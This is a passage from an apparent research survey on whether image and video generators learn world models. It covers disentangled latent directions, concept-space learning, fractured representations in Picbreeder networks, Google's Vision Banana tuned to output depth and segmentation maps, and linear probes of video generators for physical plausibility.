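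When a direction v also changes an unwanted attribute, the usual fix is to subtract the part of v that lies along that attribute's direction, u. If u has unit length, the new direction is v − (v·u)u. Shen and colleagues (2020) did this in a GAN that tended to add glasses when they made faces older. In the example, this turns v_age into u_age, which ages the face without changing the hair. The new direction separates age from hair better, but it predicts less accurately how most people will look at seventy.

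| | Moving along the age axis | Moving along the grey-hair axis |
|---|---|---|
| Axes from averages | Face ages, hair greys | Hair greys, face ages |
| Axes after subtraction | Face ages | Hair greys |
| What the interventions would do | Face ages, hair greys | Hair greys |

Separability is neither necessary nor sufficient for causal structure. Both axes in the second row are separable, but the link from age to hair is missing. The last row has that link, so its age axis is not separable.

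Matching the last row would not prove much either, because anyone can produce that pattern by taking the age axis from the first row and the hair axis from the second. The asymmetry would then come from the person who chose the vectors. The same move along an age axis would be more convincing evidence if it had different and correct effects on different people, for example by adding no grey to a bald head or to dyed hair. Some researchers avoid the problem by building an image model around a causal graph specified in advance, but then they have supplied the link from age to hair themselves.

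### Why pictures alone cannot pick the axes

The calculation assumed that the directions u_age and u_grey exist and can be found. In 2019, Locatello and colleagues proved that unlabelled data cannot identify such directions without further assumptions, even when the attributes are statistically independent. Researchers call a representation disentangled when each of its numbers tracks one such attribute.

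The reason is easiest to see with two factors. Let z₁ set an object's size and z₂ its brightness, each drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Now define

r₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and r₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

The variables r₁ and r₂ are also independent and standard normal. A second generator could take r₁ and r₂, convert them back to z₁ and z₂, and draw the picture as the first one does. It would produce the same pictures with the same frequencies, but changing r₁ would alter both size and brightness. No number of pictures could therefore be evidence for one generator over the other. The theorem extends this to any two or more independent factors that have a probability density, by converting each factor to a normal one, rotating them, and converting back.

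Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets. They found that the random starting weights and the training settings affected disentanglement more than the choice of method did, and they found no reliable way to tell which models were well disentangled without using labels.

Image generators may still have separable axes, because captions are a form of label, and a network's architecture and training procedure also favour some solutions over others. But if a generator has a separable axis for size, something besides the pictures must have helped to select it.

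Age causes grey hair, so the two are not independent, and a method that looks for independent factors cannot return both. It might return age and "greyer than usual for that age", which resembles the equations of a structural causal model, with a cause and a noise term. But it could equally return greyness and "older-looking than usual for that greyness", which reverses the causal direction.

### Edits that work before prompts do

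In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024), Park, Okawa and colleagues trained diffusion models on pictures paired with numbers giving the colour and size of the object in each, which is the kind of help the theorem requires. They describe learning as movement through a "concept space", in which each axis is one independent attribute of the data and each point is a combination of attributes.

The pictures measured 32 by 32 pixels and showed a single object at a random position. The training set contained large red, large blue and small red circles, with 2,048 pictures of each kind. The test was to draw a small blue circle, a combination that never occurred in training. Separately trained classifiers judged the colour and size of the results.

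Early in training, a request for a small blue circle produced something closer to one of the combinations in the training set. Which one depended on whether colour or size changed the pixels more, and the models also learned that attribute faster. Later, the path through concept space turned suddenly towards the correct corner. The models still drew the wrong picture from ordinary prompts at that point, so Park and colleagues tried two other methods. They added or subtracted the components for a concept, such as blue, inside the network, and they separately exaggerated the prompt, for example by raising the blue value from 0.6 to 0.7 and lowering red and green from 0.4 to 0.3.

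Over five training runs, both methods reliably produced small blue circles from about 6,000 training steps. Ordinary prompts worked from about 8,000 steps in some runs and never did in others. When the researchers put the prompt-processing part of a fully trained network into earlier versions of the same network, ordinary prompts began to work at about the same step as the edits. The network could therefore already combine the attributes at that point, and afterwards it mainly learned to connect the prompt to that ability.

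The gap was wider on photographs of celebrities. A model whose training set had no women in hats still failed to draw a woman in a hat from a prompt after two million steps. Edits could produce such pictures, and their accuracy rose at around 500,000 steps.

In another experiment, Park and colleagues deleted the word "red" from some prompts for red triangles, then asked for a blue triangle, which the training set did not contain. As the share of deleted words rose, the triangle went from blue through purple to red. They compare this with a generator that drew a red strawberry when they asked for a yellow one. Captions rarely mention that a strawberry is red, which makes it harder for a model to separate the colour from the fruit. Even with these deletions, the model had some ability that ordinary prompts did not bring out. When "red" was deleted from half of the prompts, exaggerated prompts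 reached full accuracy after about 1,000 training steps, while ordinary prompts still failed in three of five runs after 2,000.

Failure on a prompt is therefore weak evidence that a generator cannot produce something. The successful edits show that these models can recombine attributes, which a model that had only stored its training combinations could not do. The edits are not evidence about whether the models learned causal structure, because attributes in a concept space are independent by definition, so making a circle blue does not affect its size.

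### Two networks that draw the same skull

All these methods look for a good axis in an existing network. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, asked whether the network as a whole is organised so that the attributes of its images can vary sensibly. They compared networks that draw nearly identical pictures but came about in different ways.

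Each of these networks produces one image. It takes a pixel's x and y coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running it on every pixel produces the whole image. The activations of any inner neuron across all pixels also form an image, so a researcher can see what every part of the network contributes.

The first set of networks came from Picbreeder, a former website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 images, picked one or more as parents, and got a new generation of slightly mutated networks. Over many generations, with no set target, users arrived at a skull, a butterfly and an apple. Kumar and colleagues rewrote each evolved network as an ordinary layered one that performs the same computation. They then trained the same architecture from random weights to reproduce the picture, using gradient descent, the standard method.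 Training ran for 100,000 steps on all 65,536 pixels.

The evolved and trained networks produce skulls that look the same. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the two halves do not become symmetric until the output, and the earlier layers contain a patchwork of fine patterns that mostly look nothing like a skull.

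Varying one weight at a time and redrawing the picture shows the difference between the evolved and trained networks. In the evolved network that draws a skull, one weight opens and closes the mouth and another makes an eye wink. In the evolved network that draws an apple, a single weight swings the stem from side to side. Varying a weight in the trained skull network only distorts the skull, and in the trained apple network, a weight that changes the size of the fruit also changes the stem.

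Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network stores one regularity, such as symmetry, in several unconnected pieces, and entangled because things that should vary separately affect one another. The opposite is a unified factored representation. They hypothesise that conventional training tends to produce fractured entangled representations, and that large models may have them too, even if their good performance hides this.

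The comparison is relevant to world models because it shows that we can't infer from a network's correct output how it will respond to a change. But it doesn't test causal knowledge, because the left half of a skull does not cause the right half. Both halves follow from a common plan, which the evolved network encodes in one place.

### Objections and replies

The trained network may be orderly in a way that single neurons and weights don't reveal, because its features could lie along combinations of neurons, as attribute axes usually do. Kumar and colleagues tried the directions of greatest variation, a natural set of combinations, and found slightly more order but nothing close to the evolved skull. They also varied the weights in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on the choice of axes. The evolved skull still changed coherently, while the trained one still broke up. This test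 shows what a typical direction does, but a search might still find a few good directions, which is how researchers found axes in GANs.

Networks built only from the standard ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero, were also disorderly after training. The disorder therefore does not seem to require the evolved networks' unusual mixture of functions, which includes sines and bell curves.

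Picbreeder's selection process is a more serious problem for the comparison. Users chose among mutated offspring, so a network whose mutations gave attractive variations had an advantage at every generation. Varying the weights tests the same property that this selection rewarded. The trained network had one picture to copy and no information about how skulls differ, so nothing in its task favoured a separate control for the mouth.

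This is close to the problem that Locatello and colleagues described. Lehman and Stanley, two of the original authors, accept in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) that the same data usually allow several equally good ways of dividing things up. For example, between −1 and 1, y = |x| could be a V with a variable slope or part of a triangle wave with a variable frequency.

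### Making trained networks more orderly

Several papers in 2026 tested whether gradient descent can do better. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, repeatedly removed neurons that duplicated others in the same layer and retrained what was left. One network shrank from 5,477 weights to 343, and its inner images became clearer and more symmetric. The effect peaked at a particular number of layers, which differed from picture to picture, and three standard methods of removing weights did not produce it. Their score counts the weights that can change slightly while a vision-language model still recognises the object, which is a weak test of order because a weight with almost no effect on the picture also passes.

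Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, with Lehman and Stanley among them, changed the training objective instead. A second network tries to compress the activations of the first, in one version squeezing each neuron's entire image into two numbers. The first network then minimises its ordinary error plus a penalty for whatever the second fails to reconstruct:

L = L_task + λL_aux.

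The resulting butterfly networks had more symmetric and regular neurons, although the outcome varied with the random starting weights and the butterfly's small body was slightly less accurate. The same penalty helped a small network learn division modulo 97. The typical run reached 99% accuracy on unseen problems after 8,000 steps instead of 98,000. So gradient descent doesn't have to produce the disorder, although the 2025 comparison might have suggested that it does.

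Lehman and Stanley tested whether order has practical benefits. They retrained networks to gradually change one region of a picture, for instance by opening the skull's mouth, and then to change it back. After 30 cycles, they measured the damage to the rest of the picture. The evolved networks showed less damage than the trained ones in all four tasks where the change fitted their organisation. When the change was an X painted across one side of the skull, both kinds deteriorated badly.

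The targets in those four tasks came from varying weights in the evolved networks, which might have given those networks an unfair advantage. Lehman and Stanley therefore had an image-editing model draw a new open mouth and a smaller nose. The evolved network again preserved the skull better over 120 cycles, at least in overall appearance, though not every target they tried worked equally well. Adding spare neurons to the evolved networks made them forget more. A new butterfly network trained with a penalty for asymmetric activations forgot 47% less than one trained without it, while enforcing the wrong symmetry increased forgetting. The symmetry result is the most useful for the hypothesis because it does not depend on Picbreeder's unusual history.

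Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026) replaced the human users with AI agents to study that history. The skull the agents bred changed more smoothly than one trained by gradient descent, but its features were less cleanly separated than those of the skull people bred.

### From one picture to a large generator

Kumar and colleagues compare the skull with everything a large model can do, rather than with a single picture it generates, because the skull picture shows the network's output for every possible input. But the skull has 65,536 inputs and no variation among examples, while an image generator learns from billions of different pictures. Training on many skulls with open and closed mouths might force a network to represent the mouth separately. Kumar and colleagues raise this possibility and propose training one network on two skulls, then four, then very many. The butterfly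 and skull networks in the later papers still draw one picture each.

They have little direct evidence from a large image generator. In spring 2025, they asked GPT-4o for an ape holding up a hand with an extra thumb, and all three pictures they show are wrong. When they asked for a man instead, it succeeded every time. They take this to mean that the model has separate procedures for human and ape hands instead of one general way to add a thumb. The experiments by Park and colleagues suggest that the model may have been able to draw the ape's hand but the prompt failed to elicit it, and testing with prompts alone can't show which explanation is right.

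Large models may also be orderly in some areas and fractured in others. Sheppard and colleagues note that researchers have found regular internal structures for colours and days of the week in language models, but that rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can still lower performance. They suggest that the difference depends on the amount of training data. If the same holds for images, a generator could have an orderly axis for ageing in human faces, which are common in its training data, but a fractured representation of ageing in apes.

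## An image generator tuned to output depth and segmentation maps

Probes, edits and axes all require access to a network's activations, so most of the evidence so far comes from open models. Nano Banana Pro, the Google generator that did best in the lamp test, is closed. In *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (2026), Gabeur, Long and colleagues at Google tested it without examining its activations, by training it further to answer questions about a photograph by drawing the answer. They report that the tuned model, Vision Banana, matches or beats specialised systems at estimating depth and outlining objects. They conclude that learning to generate images teaches a model to understand them, much as learning to predict text teaches language models to understand text.

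### Answers coded as colours

Vision Banana takes a photograph and a written instruction and returns a picture. A short program then converts the picture's colours into measurements. Semantic segmentation assigns every pixel to a category, such as road or person. For this task, the instruction gives each category a colour, and the program matches each pixel to the category with the nearest colour. In instance segmentation, which separates objects of the same kind, the model chooses a different colour for each object. For surface normals, the directions in which surfaces face, the three components of each direction set the amounts of red, green and blue.

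Depth needs a more elaborate code, because distances have no upper limit and colours do. A distance of d metres first becomes a number between 0 and 1:

u = 1 − (1 + d/10)⁻².

A distance of two metres maps to 0.31, ten metres to 0.75 and forty metres to 0.96, so nearby distances take up most of the range. The number u then sets a position on a path from black to white along the edges of a cube whose three axes are red, green and blue. To decode a picture, the program finds the point on the path closest to each pixel's colour and reverses the formula to recover the distance.

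The team mixed data for these tasks into Nano Banana Pro's original training data "at a very low ratio", so that the model could still make ordinary pictures. Google's own models produced the segmentation labels for images from the web. The depths and surface normals came from computer-rendered scenes, so the tuning included no real depth measurements. The paper calls its results "zero-shot" because the tuning also included no training data from the benchmarks, although the model did train on the tasks.

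### The scores, and Gemini's part in them

The table compares Vision Banana with the best rival not trained on the benchmark's own data. The exception is Lotus-2, which was trained on Virtual KITTI 2, one of the four surface-normal datasets. The depth score is the share of pixels whose predicted distance is within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance. The segmentation scores are different measures of how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones.

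| Task | Vision Banana | Best rival | Use of a Gemini language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth in metres, four datasets | 0.929 | 0.918 (Depth Anything 3) | None |
| Surface normals, average error, four datasets | 18.9° | 19.6° (Lotus-2) | None |
| Semantic segmentation, Cityscapes | 69.9 | 65.2 (SAM 3) | None |
| Finding a described object, RefCOCOg | 73.8 | 73.4 (SAM 3) | By SAM 3 only |
| Finding an object by reasoning, ReasonSeg | 79.3 | 77.0 (SAM 3) | By both |
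| Instance segmentation, SA-Co/Gold | 47.5 | 24.6 (OWLv2) | By Vision Banana only |

Vision Banana's lead in both three-dimensional averages, depth and surface normals, depends on a single dataset, DIODE-Indoor. There it scored 0.917 for depth against 0.838 for Depth Anything 3, and its surface normals were off by 13.8 degrees against 18.6 for Lotus-2. Lotus-2 did slightly better on each of the other three datasets, and Depth Anything 3 did better on two of them. The depth ranking also changes with the measure, since Depth Anything 3 has the lower average relative error over the same four datasets, at 0.096 against 0.100. However, Depth Anything 3 receives the camera's optical parameters and Vision Banana does not, which makes the near-tie more impressive. On nuScenes, a set of driving scenes outside the four, Vision Banana scored 0.643 against 0.840 for UniK3D. Vision Banana rivals the specialists,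 but whether it beats them depends on the dataset and the measure.

Gemini's contribution matters most on SA-Co/Gold, where most queries name something that is absent from the picture. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite first classifies the object as present or absent, and Vision Banana draws masks only if it is classified as present. The score multiplies mask quality by the accuracy of this classification. DINO-X, an older system, nearly matches Vision Banana on mask quality (55.2 against 56.0) but has much lower classification accuracy (0.38 against 0.84), so it scores only 21.3. With Gemini's accuracy, it would have scored about 46. Gabeur and colleagues acknowledge that earlier systems would also benefit from adding a model like Gemini. On ReasonSeg, Gemini 2.5 Pro turns a question that needs reasoning into a plain description of the object, for both Vision Banana and SAM 3.

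Systems trained on a benchmark's own data still outperform Vision Banana on some tasks. SegMan-L scores 84.2 on Cityscapes, and SAM 3 scores 54.1 on SA-Co/Gold. Human raters preferred Vision Banana's images to the untuned model's in 53.5% of text-to-image comparisons and 47.8% of editing comparisons, so the tuning barely changed its ability to generate and edit images.

### From light tuning to stored knowledge

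The argument for stored knowledge relies on how little tuning the model received. A small amount of extra training can teach a model to use a colour code, the reasoning goes, but not to estimate distances as well as a specialist. Nano Banana Pro must therefore have already had the necessary representations, which "only needed to be unlocked".

The paper does not report how many examples the tuning used, how long it ran, or what the low ratio was. A low ratio helps explain why the model still draws well, but it does not limit how much the model learned about depth, because one per cent of a billion-example run would be ten million examples.

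The base model, Nano Banana Pro, is just as hard to assess because Google has not disclosed its size or training data. The data may have included depth maps and coloured masks, which are common on the web and useful for training image editors. Google also built the model on Gemini 3 Pro, which was trained to interpret text and images. If some of Nano Banana Pro's visual understanding comes from that training, as it may, the result would be weaker evidence of what a model learns by generating images.

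A direct test would be to tune an identical network, without the generative pretraining, on the same data. Gabeur and colleagues report neither this test nor any benchmark scores for the untuned Nano Banana Pro. Smaller experiments give partial answers. *Enhancing Photogrammetric Digital Surface Models with Pretrained Diffusion Models and Multimodal Conditioning* (2026) compares two copies of a cut-down Stable Diffusion 3 trained to generate maps of ground elevation. The copy that started from image-generation weights did better than the copy that started from random weights, even after the researchers tried six learning rates for the randomly initialized copy. They measured how closely the generated maps, as a group, resembled real ones, so the result does not give an error in metres.

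Pretraining that involves no image generation also helps. *Depth Anything in 360°* (2025) compares three sets of starting weights for a panoramic depth model. With random weights, the model produced coarse, unreliable depths. With weights from DINOv2, the image-analysis network from the earlier probing tests, it captured the rough structure of the scene, and it did best with weights from a network already trained on depth. In linear probes of frozen networks, *Unifying Contrastive and Generative Objectives for Visual Understanding and Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports depth errors of 0.75 for MAR and 0.76 for FLUID, both image generators, against 0.64 for CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions. A stronger generator might close that gap, but these results make it doubtful that generating images is a uniquely good way to learn about scenes, even if it teaches a model something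 about them.

Li and colleagues' definition also requires a model to use the depth information it stores. Tuning changes the weights, so a good depth map from Vision Banana doesn't show that Nano Banana Pro relied on depth when it placed a shadow. Chen and colleagues had to edit Stable Diffusion's activations to show that it used depth.

### Two open versions

In November 2026, two teams published open versions of the method, both named *Open Vision Banana*. Jadon, Pariza and colleagues (2026) tuned the 4- and 9-billion-weight versions of the generator FLUX.2 Klein, and Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) tuned Qwen-Image-2.1. Google had not disclosed its optimiser, training schedule, task mixture or image resolution, so both teams had to choose their own.

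Both versions used a lot of data. Jadon and colleagues collected between 2.1 and 3.8 million training pairs and updated all the weights of the generator's main network for 100,000 steps, with 192 examples per step. Lin and colleagues used 1.1 million records but trained only a small add-on to a frozen network.

On Cityscapes, the larger FLUX model scored 65.6 in a single pass, below Vision Banana's 69.9, but reached 73.9 when the team ran it 20 times with different colour assignments and took a majority vote for each pixel. Lin and colleagues' model scored below Vision Banana on every benchmark.

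Jadon and colleagues tested the smaller FLUX model on ReasonSeg before and after tuning, with a language model rewriting the questions, and its score rose from 24.1 to 67.9. They quote another paper's score of 70.2 for the untuned Nano Banana Pro on the original questions. If that score is right, Google's model had most of this ability before tuning, as Gabeur and colleagues argue, while the FLUX model did not, or at least could not express it.

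Some of the improvement in the FLUX models came from learning the colour code. To measure how well the larger model outlined regions, apart from how well it coloured them, Jadon and colleagues assigned each region it drew to the correct category, whatever its colour. This corrected score was already 83.6 after 12,500 steps and ended near 86, while the ordinary score rose from 51 to 68 over most of the run. So the model could outline regions long before it could reliably colour them as instructed. But it had already processed 2.4 million examples by 12,500 steps, so it may have learned to outline regions during the tuning. In a shorter run that kept each category's colour fixed, the model memorised the pairs, and its score fell from 53.9 to 7.1 when the instructions changed the colours.

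Tuning seems to have improved the network's representations here, as well as making them easier to read. Jadon and colleagues took activations from the network before and after tuning, using an empty prompt, and tested them on tasks it had not been trained on. In the smaller model, the share of pictures in which a simple algorithm could locate an object from the activations rose from 39.3% to 47.6%, and accuracy at matching points between two views of a room rose from 27.6% to 40.7%. The larger model improved less. There would be little reason for these scores to rise if tuning had taught only a colour code.

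Lin and colleagues' model got the relative layout of rooms mostly right but not their size in metres. On NYUv2, a set of indoor photographs, its depth estimates were within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance for only 49.7% of pixels, against 94.8% for Vision Banana. Rescaling each depth map so that its median matched the true median raised the share to 92.6%. The scale also varied with the starting noise, even for the same photograph. Combining ten runs of an earlier version raised its uncorrected score from 34.8% to 51.6%. Gabeur and colleagues attribute Vision Banana's accuracy on scale to the knowledge in its base model. That may be correct, but the comparison can't confirm it because the base models and the tuning data both differ.

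### Veo 3 without tuning

Testing a generator without tuning it avoids the question of what the tuning added. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave Google's video generator Veo 3 a starting picture and an instruction, such as to turn all the edges into black outlines. They made twelve videos for each of 62 tasks and judged for themselves how many solved the task.

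| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Sharpening a blurred picture | 100% |
| Outlining edges | 92% |
| Driving a robot to a marked area | 58% |
| Covering each object in its own colour | 33% |
| Leading a mouse through a maze to cheese | 17% |
| Popping numbered bubbles in order | 8% |

"Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners" measures seven tasks more systematically. In five-by-five mazes, Veo 3 found a legal route at least once in ten attempts 78% of the time, compared with 14% for its predecessor, Veo 2. In segmentation, its masks had an average overlap of 0.74 with the true ones, about the same as Nano Banana's. That score uses the best frame from ten videos, and picking that frame requires already having the true masks. The score fell to 0.66 when the prompt asked for a white background instead of a green one, perhaps because green screens are common in videos. When the task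 was to complete a symmetrical pattern, the best and worst prompt wordings differed by up to 64 percentage points.

Wiedemer and colleagues therefore treat their scores as a lower limit on what the model can do, which fits Park and colleagues' finding that a prompt can fail to bring out an existing ability. But some of the successes may be due to the language model that rewrites each instruction in Google's interface. The researchers think it probably solved the Sudoku puzzles, though they found that Gemini 2.5 Pro alone could not reliably solve the mazes, the symmetry task or the robot task from the picture.

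Veo 3 failed at depth maps and surface normals, two tasks that Vision Banana did well. Its depth maps only separated the foreground from the background, and it gave inconsistent colours to two cubes in the same picture. It may have lacked the information or been unable to follow the colour code. Tuning Veo 3 as Google tuned Nano Banana Pro might help show which, and Gabeur and colleagues suggest studying video generators next.

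Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) later reported less favourable results in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?*, which tested Veo 3 on twelve kinds of reasoning, with six videos per case. The model could find large, distinct objects and follow short paths, but it failed on long routes and had trouble with depth and changes of viewpoint. They conclude that video models are "not yet reliable" as reasoners on their own. Wiedemer and colleagues take any success as a sign of ability, while Guo and colleagues asked whether the model could be trusted, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Veo 3 dates from May 2025, and newer generators may do better.

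*Is Nano Banana Pro a Low-Level Vision All-Rounder?* (Zuo, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested Nano Banana Pro without fine-tuning on 14 tasks and 40 datasets. The model's results often looked better than those of specialised systems but matched the reference images less closely, because it invented plausible detail. A generator can thus replace what is in the photograph with what is likely to be there.

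### What-if versions of the same tasks

Nearly all these tasks involve the scene as it is. A network can predict the depth of a photographed room correctly by learning which depths go with which appearances, which is association, the first of Pearl's levels. To test beyond this level, a researcher would change something in the scene and ask for the same kind of map.

| Existing task | What-if version | What a correct answer would show |
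|---|---|---|
| Depth of a room with a chair | Depth after someone removes the chair | The floor and wall behind it, with all other distances unchanged |
| Surface normals of a box | Normals after the box tips onto its side | All its faces turned by the same 90 degrees |
| Outline of a ball's shadow | Outline after the lamp is lowered | A longer shadow that still meets the ball |
| Outlines of stacked blocks | Outlines after the bottom block is taken away | The upper blocks in new positions |

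Vision Banana would suit such a test well because its pictures can be decoded into depths in metres. Suppose the chair is two metres away, the wall behind it is five metres away, and the chair is removed. The encoded depth u should rise from 0.31 to 0.56 where the chair hid the wall, and stay the same wherever the chair hid nothing. A researcher could then measure both the intended change and any unwanted ones. The test would need scenes where the floor and wall simply continue behind the chair, because a photograph doesn't show what the chair hides and the correct depth would otherwise be unpredictable.

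The model could answer by removing the chair from the photograph and then estimating the depth of the edited picture, which would mostly test its image editing. It could also draw the new depth map directly from the original. That would be closer to a test of a world model in the strong sense, because the model would have to work out the effect of the removal without seeing the result.

The benchmarks that Gabeur and colleagues report don't include such a task, and neither do the main benchmarks of the two open versions. Two of the Veo 3 tasks come closer. In one, a hand removes objects from a scene one at a time. Half the videos succeeded, but the test only required that at least three objects be removed and didn't measure what remained. In the other, objects fall on the Earth or on the Moon, and half the videos for each were judged successful by eye. A stricter version would time the falls,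 since a drop from the same height takes about two and a half times as long on the Moon.

Küchler and colleagues used a better design with their lamp photographs, because a second photograph of each room shows the true answer. Someone could do the same for depth by scanning a room with a depth camera, removing the chair and scanning the room again.

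## Reading physical plausibility from video generators

The probes of Stable Diffusion read where things are in a still picture. A video also contains events, and some events are physically impossible, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. If a video generator models a scene over time, its activations should differ between possible and impossible events. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (Esmati, Nath and colleagues, 2026) found such a difference in three open generators, WAN-1.3B, CogVideoX-2B and LTX-2B. Earlier tests had found that generated videos often break physical laws, especially outside the range of the training data, which is why the paper's subtitle suggests that these models "know more than they show".

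### Possible and impossible events

Psychologists test infants' understanding of physics by showing them two scenes that are identical except that one breaks a physical rule, then measuring how long they look at each. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) applied this test to V-JEPA, a network that predicts the hidden parts of a video in an abstract representation instead of in pixels. V-JEPA needs no labelled examples for the test because its prediction error serves as a measure of surprise, as looking time does for infants.

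A diffusion model makes no such prediction, so Esmati and colleagues trained probes on labelled videos from IntPhys and InfLevel instead. In IntPhys, objects vanish behind a screen, change shape while out of sight, or reappear in the wrong place. InfLevel tests gravity, solidity and continuity in longer scenes. Each impossible video is paired with a possible one that has the same objects and setting, so a probe can't succeed by recognising the scene.

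### Running the generator backwards

A generator normally computes activations only for videos it generates, which have no labels. To probe it on a video from IntPhys, researchers have to give the model that video as it would look partway through generation. The easy way is to add random noise, as Zhan and colleagues did with photographs. Esmati and colleagues object that a deterministic sampler, which adds no randomness during generation, reaches each video from one starting noise along one path. A video with random noise added is usually not on that path, so they ran the sampler in reverse instead.

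In their notation, time runs from t = 0 for pure noise to t = 1 for the finished video. The network estimates a velocity v, the direction and rate at which the latent Z should change, and each generation step computes

Z_{k+1} = Z_k + Δt · v(Z_k, t_k).

Undoing this step exactly would mean subtracting the same velocity, but that velocity depends on Z_k, the unknown. Esmati and colleagues used the velocity at the known end of the step instead:

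Z_k = Z_{k+1} − Δt · v(Z_{k+1}, t_{k+1}).

They started from the VAE latent of the finished video and took 100 such steps back to noise. The approximation is good when the velocity changes little within a step, and the total error shrinks roughly in proportion to the step size. When they generated forwards from the recovered noise, they got the original video with minor artefacts.

They recorded the output of each network's 28 to 30 layers, called transformer blocks. They then averaged each block's activations over the whole clip, fitted a linear classifier on 60% of the videos to tell possible from impossible ones, and tested it on the rest.

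### Generators against encoders

Halfway along the path, the probes on WAN-1.3B were right for 81.27% of videos, averaged over both collections. The same kind of probe reached 71.36% on V-JEPA 2 ViT-L, a version of V-JEPA's successor. Probes on the VAE latents did no better than guessing. All three generators beat all four encoders, which analyse videos but do not generate them. The encoders were two sizes of V-JEPA 2 and two of VideoMAE, a network that learns by filling in masked pixels.

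This result matters to the dispute over LeCun's approach, which V-JEPA follows. But the two percentages are averages over all the blocks of each network, which puts V-JEPA at a disadvantage. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) found that V-JEPA 2's accuracy on IntPhys stays near 50% for the first third of the network and then jumps to between 85% and 95%. A network that scored 50% in a third of its layers and 85% in the others would average 73%. WAN's best block reached 88.9%, which is within V-JEPA 2's 85% to 95% range. So the generator may lead mostly because physical plausibility can be read from more of its layers.

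The ranking also depends on the probe. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) compares linear probes with attentive probes, which receive a clip's patches separately and can relate one moment to another. It tests them on IntPhys 2 and on pairs from Minimal Video Pairs (MVP), a collection of similar-looking videos with opposite answers. More than half of the MVP pairs it uses come from InfLevel. An IntPhys 2 scene counts as correct only if both possible clips get higher plausibility scores than both impossible ones, which happens by chance one time in six. An MVP pair counts as correct only if both answers are right.

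| Network | IntPhys 2, linear | IntPhys 2, attentive | MVP, linear | MVP, attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTX-Video (generator) | 49.7% | 48.4% | 50.2% | 83.0% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 38.6% | 66.0% | 47.9% | 94.4% |
| VideoMAE | 31.4% | 73.9% | 35.8% | 91.9% |

The generator outperforms both encoders with linear probes, as Esmati and colleagues found, but comes last with attentive probes. The IntPhys 2 figures are rough because the test used only 51 scenes, but the same reversal appears on MVP. LTX-Video seems to store information about plausibility in a form that a linear probe can read easily, while the encoders seem to contain more information that a stronger probe can extract.

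*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a much harder test than its predecessor, with photorealistic scenes and moving cameras. People score almost perfectly on it, while most models score at chance. When Esmati and colleagues repeated their probing on it, accuracy fell to between about 55% and 68% for every generator and encoder, where guessing gives 50%. Whatever the probes detect in simple scenes carries over only weakly to realistic ones.

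A further experiment used linear probes to estimate physical quantities, rather than judge plausibility, in simulated videos of a thrown ball. The probes recovered the launch position with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 1.00. For launch speed, R² was 0.88 in WAN-1.3B and at least 0.99 in the two larger generators. Probes on V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE did about as well. Esmati and colleagues do not report the same probes on the VAE latent, from which a linear probe might already recover the ball's position.

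### What the latent already contains

Because plausibility could be read from the latents only at chance, Esmati and colleagues concluded that the transformer constructs the signal. But in the reverse run, every activation is a function of the latent and the prompt, so no block can contain more information about the event than those two inputs do. The transformer can only make that information easier to read.

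Ghorbani (2026), in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, tested how easily the information in the latent can be read out. Averaging a latent over time discards the order of the frames, so the average is poorly suited to detecting events such as a ball vanishing. Ghorbani kept the time axis and divided the picture into a 4 by 4 grid, but linear probes still did little better than chance on the 360 labelled videos of IntPhys. Ghorbani then trained a linear probe on the absolute size of the change in each grid cell from one latent frame to the next. This probe picked the possible video out of a pair 77.9% of the time, and 79.6% when it was also given the grid itself.

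Classifying a single video without its twin is harder, and the best of these probes reached only 62% on that task. WAN averaged 81% over the two collections, so the transformer probably does add something. Whether the result meets Li and colleagues' criterion that a model must be learned depends on which functions count as simple. A linear function of the latent can't recover plausibility, but a linear function of local changes recovers a good part of it.

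### Physics, rarity or numerical error

Ghorbani's result suggests that the probes may detect whether an event is unusual rather than whether it is physically possible. Vanishing balls are rare in training videos, and a network may process any unusual event differently, whether or not it breaks a physical law. Ghorbani found that the single largest change in a video doesn't predict whether the video is possible, so looking for a glitch isn't enough. But a probe could combine several signs of an unusual event without any representation of why the event is impossible.

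The reverse run can also produce a false positive. Its error depends on how sharply the velocity changes along the path. If the path to an unusual video curves more, the error will be larger for impossible videos, and a probe might learn to recognise that error rather than the physical violation.

Esmati and colleagues ran an experiment that bears on the second worry, that the probe simply measures error from the reverse run. They repeated the reverse run on WAN-1.3B with 20 steps instead of 100, which should make the error about five times as large. If the probe were measuring error, it should still have worked well. Instead its accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.57, although the 20-step noise still reproduced the videos with only mild loss of quality. A more accurate method of taking the 20 steps restored some of the probe's accuracy. These results count against the worry, though large errors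 could have blurred a pattern that small ones leave intact.

They argue that the physical information is in the path the model would follow if its steps were infinitely small. A run with larger steps ends near the right noise but passes through different states on the way, so it loses that information.

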